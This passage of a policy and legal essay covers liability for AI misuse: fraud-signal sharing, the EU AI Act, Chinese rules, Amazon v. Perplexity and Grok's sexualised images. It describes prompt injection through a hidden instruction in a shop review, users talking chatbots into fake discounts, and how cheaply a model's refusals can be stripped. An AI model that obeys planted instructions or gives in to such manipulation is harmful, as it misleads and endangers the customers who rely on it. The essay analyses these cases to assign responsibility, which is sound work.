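Anthropic says it shares technical signs of the fraud it finds with other AI companies, cloud firms and authorities. These might include internet addresses or payment card details, which don't reveal what people asked but can be quickly replaced by a fraudster. Patterns in the prompts are harder to change, and monitoring across several companies would require them. But they also reveal more about what people asked, since even an embedding, a numerical representation of text, preserves much of a conversation's meaning.

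Companies can disguise some of these details by sharing a hash, a code computed from the original that cannot simply be reversed. Two companies can then check whether they have banned the same card without exchanging its number. Hashing protects phone numbers poorly, because a computer can try every possible number.

Sharing warnings also spreads mistakes. If the provider in the example passed on every alarm, other companies would receive warnings about roughly 10,000 innocent accounts along with the 95 malicious sessions, and some people might lose access to several services at once. Sharing only cases that a person has confirmed would prevent most of these mistakes but delay the warnings. People would also need a way to appeal a warning to the company that issued it.

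Competition law is a further constraint because it generally restricts agreements between rivals about prices or which customers to refuse. Sharing the address of a server used for fraud is unlikely to cause difficulty, but a rule that no member may serve a customer banned by another could look like a boycott. Anthropic's case is delicate because the accused are its competitors. It is probably safest for companies to share evidence, perhaps through an independent body that never handles prices or business plans, and to decide separately what to do.

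A recipient may also decide to do nothing. Okta told Cloudflare about two web addresses used by the reseller with 881 users. Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of one and had declined to act on the other by mid-July 2026.

### Testing models together

Jones and colleagues recommended testing models in combination, and repeating the tests after release because each new model could create new risks. The work grows quickly, since twenty models make 190 pairs, the next release adds 20 more, and some operations use three or four models. Testers could reduce it by pairing each new closed model with only the two or three most capable open-weight ones. A government institute could run these tests without rivals having to show each other unreleased models.

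It is less clear what a developer should do with a bad result. If its model's harmless answers help a weaker model do damage, refusing to give them would also turn away the many people who ask for ordinary reasons. The developer could instead use the result to decide which subjects to monitor across accounts, or delay releasing a particular ability until defenders have had time to prepare.

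## Who is legally answerable

Developers can mostly choose how to respond to a risk in their models, unless a law or contract requires a particular response. Suppose a stranger posts a review on a boot shop's website with an instruction hidden in it. The shop's chatbot reads the review and then tells a customer that a pair of summer walking boots is safe to use with crampons on ice. She buys the boots, falls and breaks her wrist.

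The stranger who wrote the review is most to blame, but the shop may have only a false name and a throwaway email address for them. The customer asked an honest question, which leaves the shop, which put the chatbot on its website, and the developer, whose model followed the instructions in the review.

### When a business has to stand by its chatbot

The customer would probably start with the shop. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided the best-known case of this kind, Moffatt v. Air Canada, in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could take his flight and then apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. He did, and the airline refused his request. Hinojosa uses the case in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* to argue that businesses should answer for their chatbots' promises.

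Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It found negligent misrepresentation, meaning the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its statements accurate. The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning follows ordinary law and would apply well to the boot shop. A court would ask whether the shop took reasonable care, and the shop may struggle to show that it did if it lets strangers' reviews into its chatbot's prompt.

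Hinojosa would go further and apply the law of agency, under which a business can be bound by someone who acts for it. An agent has actual authority to do what the business has permitted. It has apparent authority when the business's own conduct leads a reasonable customer to believe that the agent has permission. A customer could claim more under apparent authority than for negligent misrepresentation. If a chatbot wrongly offers 80% off a €200 pair of boots, a customer who relies on apparent authority could demand the boots for €40. If she relies on negligent misrepresentation, she could usually recover only what the mistake cost her, such as the train fare to the shop.

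The argument holds only if the customer reasonably believed the business had approved the chatbot's offer. Hinojosa describes a customer of a small British business who reportedly spent an hour persuading its chatbot to create a discount and raise it to 80%, then placed an order worth thousands of pounds. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. The story comes from a Reddit post, and no court has ruled on it. But a customer who worked that hard for a discount could hardly say he thought the business had approved it. The man who got a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a car for $1 would have the same difficulty.

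If a stranger's hidden instruction makes a shop's chatbot give a customer a false answer, the customer has done nothing wrong and has no way to notice the problem. She can reasonably believe the answer, so the shop may be more likely to be liable than if she had attacked the chatbot herself.

Hinojosa thinks a standard disclaimer should not protect the business, because allowing that would undermine the trust that an official service channel invites. A disclaimer can matter in other kinds of cases. In 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in a defamation case after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a radio host, Mark Walters, had embezzled money. OpenAI had warned users about errors, and the journalist had not believed the answer. A shop that invites customers to ask about its own boots has a weaker excuse than the maker of a general chatbot.

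### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers companies that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever those companies are based. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces that provision as amended. Authorities enforce the Act with fines, so it gives the customer with the broken wrist no simple claim for money. She would rely mainly on her own country's contract and negligence law. A separate EU directive on defective products also covers software, but it applies only to products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

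The Act uses "provider" both for a company that develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the market under its own name (the developer) and for one that does the same with a finished AI system, such as a chatbot. A boot shop that has a chatbot built under its own brand may be a provider in the second sense, while one that rents a ready-made chatbot is a deployer.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its developer must keep technical documentation for the authorities, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data, and appoint a representative if it is based outside the EU. The developer must also inform companies that build on the model about its intended tasks, acceptable uses and technical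 requirements.

The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carry "systemic risk", meaning that they could seriously affect health, safety or society across the EU. Their developers must notify the Commission within two weeks, though they can argue that their model does not carry this risk. They must also test the model against attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

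None of this requires the developer to know what the boot shop wrote in its system prompt, or that customers' reviews end up there. The law requires the developer to give the shop information, but the shop passes very little back unless something serious goes wrong.

#### People who alter a model

Someone who alters a model can take over the developer's duties. The Commission's 2025 guidelines set the threshold at one third of the computing power used to train the original. Training computation is commonly estimated as proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Retraining usually leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so the threshold is roughly one third of the original number of tokens. If a developer trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, someone else would have to retrain it on more than 5 trillion to take over those duties. Removing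 its refusals might take 10 million tokens, which is 500,000 times fewer.

The threshold therefore misses almost everyone who publishes models without safeguards. They may still count as providers under a broader test. According to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, the underlying question is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which the Commission assesses case by case. Removing the safeguards from a very capable model arguably changes its risk a great deal. But the Commission's FAQ says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they pass the one-third mark, so action against a small producer looks unlikely. The guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation of the Act, and the EU's Court of Justice could read it differently.

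Even a modifier who passes the threshold usually has to document only the changes and the new training data. But if the model has systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

#### Open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models do not have to write technical documentation, provide information to companies that build on the model, or appoint an EU representative. To qualify for this exemption, they must publish the weights, architecture and usage information under a free licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model, and they must not charge for it. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the content used for training. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so the most capable open models carry the same duties as closed ones.

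Those duties are easier to meet before release than after it, when the developer may not learn of an incident it would have to report.

#### What deployers owe

Businesses that only use AI (deployers) have lighter duties. The Act requires the chatbot's provider, which may be the business's own supplier, to ensure that customers can tell they are dealing with a machine. Deployers must label deepfakes. Until July 2026 they also had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they need only take measures to support that understanding, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

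The Act requires much more of deployers of high-risk systems, such as those that help choose job applicants or decide who receives public services. These deployers will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. A chatbot that sells boots is not on the high-risk list. The Act's main requirement for chatbots is that they tell users they are machines, which would not stop this one from giving the dangerous advice about crampons.

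The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, postponed the high-risk rules but left most others unchanged. White & Case gives the new dates, as does *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The dates for models come from the Commission.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
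| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can fine developers of these models; people must be able to tell that a chatbot is a machine |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material; systems already on the market before August must mark their output as AI-generated |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
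| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems in products such as medical devices |

The postponement gives businesses time to prepare while technical standards are unfinished. It also means a job applicant wrongly rejected by an AI system in 2026 cannot yet rely on the Act's rules about human oversight.

### China's two tiers

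China puts more responsibility on the company that deals with the public. Its 2023 rules treat any company that offers generative AI to the public, even through another company's API, as the producer of what the AI generates. If the boot shop were in Chengdu, the regulator could treat the advice about crampons as the shop's own, even though someone else trained the model and a stranger planted the instruction.

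When the company discovers illegal output, it must stop the output, correct the model and report the matter. It must also warn, restrict or suspend users who break the law. A business that rents its model cannot retrain it, so in practice it would have to use filters or ask its supplier for help.

The register's two tiers follow the same division. An application registered locally runs on a model already filed nationally, so the authorities can rely on the assessment of the model and concentrate on the product. Digital Policy Alert reports that products already in use must prominently display the model's name and its filing or registration number. A customer who gets a dangerous answer can therefore find out which model produced it. Neither the AI Act nor American law guarantees this.

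Registration reaches businesses that add only a system prompt, which the EU's model rules barely touch. It still misses much of what happens later. A shop can rewrite its prompt the day after it registers, customers can type whatever they like, and strangers can keep posting reviews. Copies that people run privately also escape the register. The register identifies the company behind a product, but not who wrote the instruction that caused the harm.

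Treating a company as the producer of what its chatbot writes gives it a strong reason to check the output, but also to block anything doubtful. The incentive to block matters more in China because the rules that treat companies this way also require generated content to uphold "core socialist values". A company that fears punishment for a political answer will probably filter out many lawful questions too, so the Chinese rules are a poor guide to the effects of similar duties where the law protects speech.

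### Amazon v. Perplexity

American courts would probably decide the boot shop's case under state law on negligence and misrepresentation. They have said more about a different problem, in which a user sends an agent to a website whose operator wants to keep it out.

Perplexity's Comet browser includes an optional AI assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and to stay in the public parts of its website. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*, Amazon alleged that Comet entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself, so Amazon could not tell it from a person. In an October 2025 letter, Amazon objected that Comet was evading identification and cited reports that it was vulnerable to prompt injection.

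When the blocks and the letter failed, Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

#### The two rulings

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in northern California, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until a court decides the case. A customer may let the assistant into her account, but the account is on Amazon's computers, and Chesney held that the customer's permission could not replace Amazon's, which Amazon had clearly refused in its letter. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she relied on Facebook v. Power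 Ventures, in which a company had kept using Facebook accounts with their owners' consent after Facebook told it to stop. She also ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had collected, but the appeals court suspended the injunction while it considered the case.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the judges began with how the assistant works. It takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the page. The assistant carries out those instructions in the user's browser, and only the browser communicates with Amazon.

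The judges concluded that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers itself. They also concluded that it had not done so through the assistant, because the CFAA concerns access by a person and the assistant, however advanced, is a tool. On the facts before the court, "it is the user who 'accesses' Amazon's computers". Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that in Power Ventures, by contrast, the company's own systems had caused messages to go out directly on Facebook.

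The CFAA is also a criminal law, and courts resolve ambiguities in criminal laws in favour of the accused. The judges worried that a ruling for Amazon could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access. They also found Amazon's security concerns unconvincing.

#### What the ruling leaves open

Liability depends heavily on where the browser runs. Suppose a second company offers the same shopping assistant but runs the browser on its own servers. Its customer types the same request and gets the same boots, but the company could be liable for hacking because its machine contacts Amazon directly. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid such direct connections. That makes sense for the companies, but a browser's location is a poor guide to who decides what the agent does, because a company can control the agent just as much by sending instructions to its customer's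 laptop.

The Software & Information Industry Association raised a similar objection when it supported Amazon's request for a rehearing. According to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026), the group argued that the judges had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control and left it unclear when an agent's operator is legally responsible for what the agent does. The digital rights group EFF, which had filed a brief opposing Amazon's position, thinks the court was right that users operate the tool. Both have a point, since Perplexity's servers determine which clicks carry out the user's task.

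The judges did not have to consider an assistant that someone else had hijacked. If hidden text on a web page made the assistant enter an account its user never meant to open, it would be odd to say that the user had entered it intentionally. Under the same reasoning, Perplexity would not have accessed the account either. The person who planted the text might have, but a court would then have to decide whether planting text on a web page can count as accessing a computer.

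The court expressly did not decide claims in tort (the law of wrongs such as negligence), and it left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman compares the case with one from 2007 about software that ticket brokers used to buy scarce tickets. Goldman says the brokers ran the software, but Ticketmaster still won on several legal grounds against the company that supplied it. Amazon might likewise succeed with other claims.

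Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case on 18 August (Yona, 2026). On 10 September the court again refused to keep Perplexity out (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies more on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. That accusation could matter a great deal if it concerns how the assistant works, because the August ruling rests on those facts. The ruling also addressed only whether Amazon was likely to win, so the trial court could reach a different result on fuller evidence.

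### Grok's sexualised images

Perplexity, its users and Amazon each controlled part of what happened in that case, but in the Grok case one company controlled almost all of it. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users asked the chatbot to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them undressed or in revealing clothes. Grok posted many of the results publicly. The same company trained the model, ran the service and owned X, where the images spread.

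In January 2026 the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation of X under the UK's Online Safety Act. The European Commission opened one under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and California's attorney general began investigating xAI. The British and European investigations cover how X, as the platform where the images appeared, assesses risks and handles illegal material, while California's concerns xAI as the company that made the tool.

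It was clear which company could have acted, because the same company could read the requests, see the images, retrain or filter the model, delete the posts and ban the accounts. That same month, it limited image generation to paying subscribers and then blocked some edits of real people. The users who asked for the images may also have committed crimes, but the company's precautions are just as relevant if they did.

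The AI Act was of limited help because its original list of banned practices did not include systems that make such images. The 2026 amendments added a ban that covers pictures, video and audio. They also gave the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for general-purpose models, power over certain systems built by the developer of the underlying model and over AI built into very large platforms. In an EU case like Grok's, a single regulator could now examine the model, the chatbot and its place on the platform together. But the ban takes effect only from 2 December 2026, so regulators cannot use it to punish what happened in January.

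The new ban will be much harder to apply to someone who downloads an image model and runs it at home. The Act does not treat people who use AI for purely personal purposes as deployers, so they have to be dealt with under ordinary criminal law. The police would first have to find the person without a platform's logs.

### What terms of use can enforce

Developers rely on contracts to govern uses that no law addresses. A developer's usage policy binds a shop that opens an API account. The shop may add its own rules for visitors, and a supplier between the developer and the shop may add more. Each contract binds only those who accept it, so the developer usually has no agreement with the shop's customers, and nobody has one with the owner of an outside web page that contains a hidden instruction.

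A contract works best when the party enforcing it can see a breach and withdraw something valuable. A developer can close the account of a supplier that runs chatbots for a thousand shops, so the supplier has good reason to comply. A shop has much less power over an anonymous visitor, who can return under another name. Suing is rarely worthwhile because the shop would have to prove its losses. Chipotle, for example, might have had difficulty doing so if it had sued the people who used its chatbot for programming.

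Terms of use are even weaker when they apply to a downloaded model. The developer could sue a large company that openly ignored the licence, but it could not enforce it against someone whose rented server nobody can trace.

Amazon's dispute with Meta shows how terms of use and technical blocks support each other. In September 2026, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from its new assistant, Muse, Amazon began blocking Muse with a notice that an unauthorised agent was breaking the Conditions of Use "to which our customers have agreed". According to Constantin, Amazon told reporters that Muse did not identify itself and seemed to store customers' login details, while Meta said that Muse could not see their passwords. The block took effect immediately, without needing a court ruling.

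That notice also reveals a weakness in Amazon's position, since the people who accepted the Conditions of Use are its customers, and it would lose business by suing them or closing their accounts. To use the terms against Meta or Perplexity, Amazon would have to show that the company had accepted them itself or had wrongly caused customers to break them. The law firm Pearl Cohen expects the main disputes to be over contracts and whether websites can enforce them against automated agents.

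Courts may hesitate to give such terms too much force. Goldman points out that people could face serious legal risk in ordinary browsing if they had to check each website's terms before using an assistant. But Amazon had clearly stated what it did not want, and websites need some way to keep out hostile traffic. A reasonable compromise might be to let websites require agents to identify themselves, but to scrutinise more closely any ban that mainly protects a website from competition. A shop has a stronger interest in knowing whether a visitor is a machine than in stopping that machine from comparing prices.

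Companies also use contracts to pass risk to others. In its letter, Amazon complained that Perplexity's terms gave Perplexity broad rights to collect passwords and payment details but disclaimed responsibility for keeping them secure. Amazon was preparing to sue, so its description is not neutral, but software companies commonly limit their liability in this way. If a boot shop compensates an injured customer, its contract with the chatbot's supplier may cap what the shop can recover at a few months' fees.

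### Where the duties should fall

Placing a duty on developers makes most sense when one precaution protects many deployers. Under a well-known American test, failing to take a precaution is negligent if B < PL, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose hidden instructions cause each of 10,000 shops an expected loss of €300 a year. No shop would find it worthwhile to pay €2,000 a year for a security review. But their combined expected loss is €3 million a year, so if the developer could prevent most of it by spending €1 million on extra training, the precaution would be worth the cost.

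The same test favours a duty on deployers when the danger depends on their own choices. A programmer at the shop could keep customer reviews out of the chatbot's prompt in an afternoon. The developer does not know that the shop uses reviews, and a rule that made it answerable for every such choice would push it to inspect its customers' products or turn small customers away. Hinojosa argues on similar grounds that businesses should be held to their chatbots' promises, because the business chooses to use the chatbot and can supervise it, while the customer cannot check what it tells her.

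Many small businesses install a chatbot plugin with a copied system prompt and cannot judge its security. Making them pay still protects customers, who are even less able to judge it, but it improves the plugin only if the business can recover the money from the plugin's maker or switch to a better plugin. If the law barred suppliers from disclaiming liability for basic flaws, such as letting visitors forge system messages, the cost would fall on the company able to fix them, though the plugin would probably become more expensive.

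Users should answer for what they deliberately try to do. Holding them responsible for much more would be unfair, because someone who asks an assistant to buy boots cannot supervise every click. The Ninth Circuit's ruling creates some danger of that unfairness. It protects users from one reading of a criminal law, but it also treats them as the people who accessed Amazon, and Amazon can still enforce its terms against them. Companies might design agents so that the legal risk stays with the user, who knows the least about what the agent is doing.

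Liability is harder to settle for downloaded models because developers can no longer change the copies. If developers had to pay for all harm done with them, few could afford to publish a capable model, and clinics and researchers would lose the benefits along with criminals. But developers would have less reason to test a model before release if they owed nothing afterwards. The EU imposes light duties for most open models and full duties for the most capable. This is a sensible compromise, though it depends on computing power, an imperfect measure of danger.

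All these rules depend on evidence that the injured customer does not have. She may have a screenshot of the advice about crampons, but she cannot tell from it whether the error came from the model, the shop's prompt or the stranger's review. The shop and its provider hold the logs, if anyone kept them. A duty to record where each passage in the prompt came from, and to disclose that record when someone is seriously hurt, would help a court decide whether the shop or the developer is answerable. It would also require storing more of what customers write, so the shop would need to limit how long it kept the records and who could read them.
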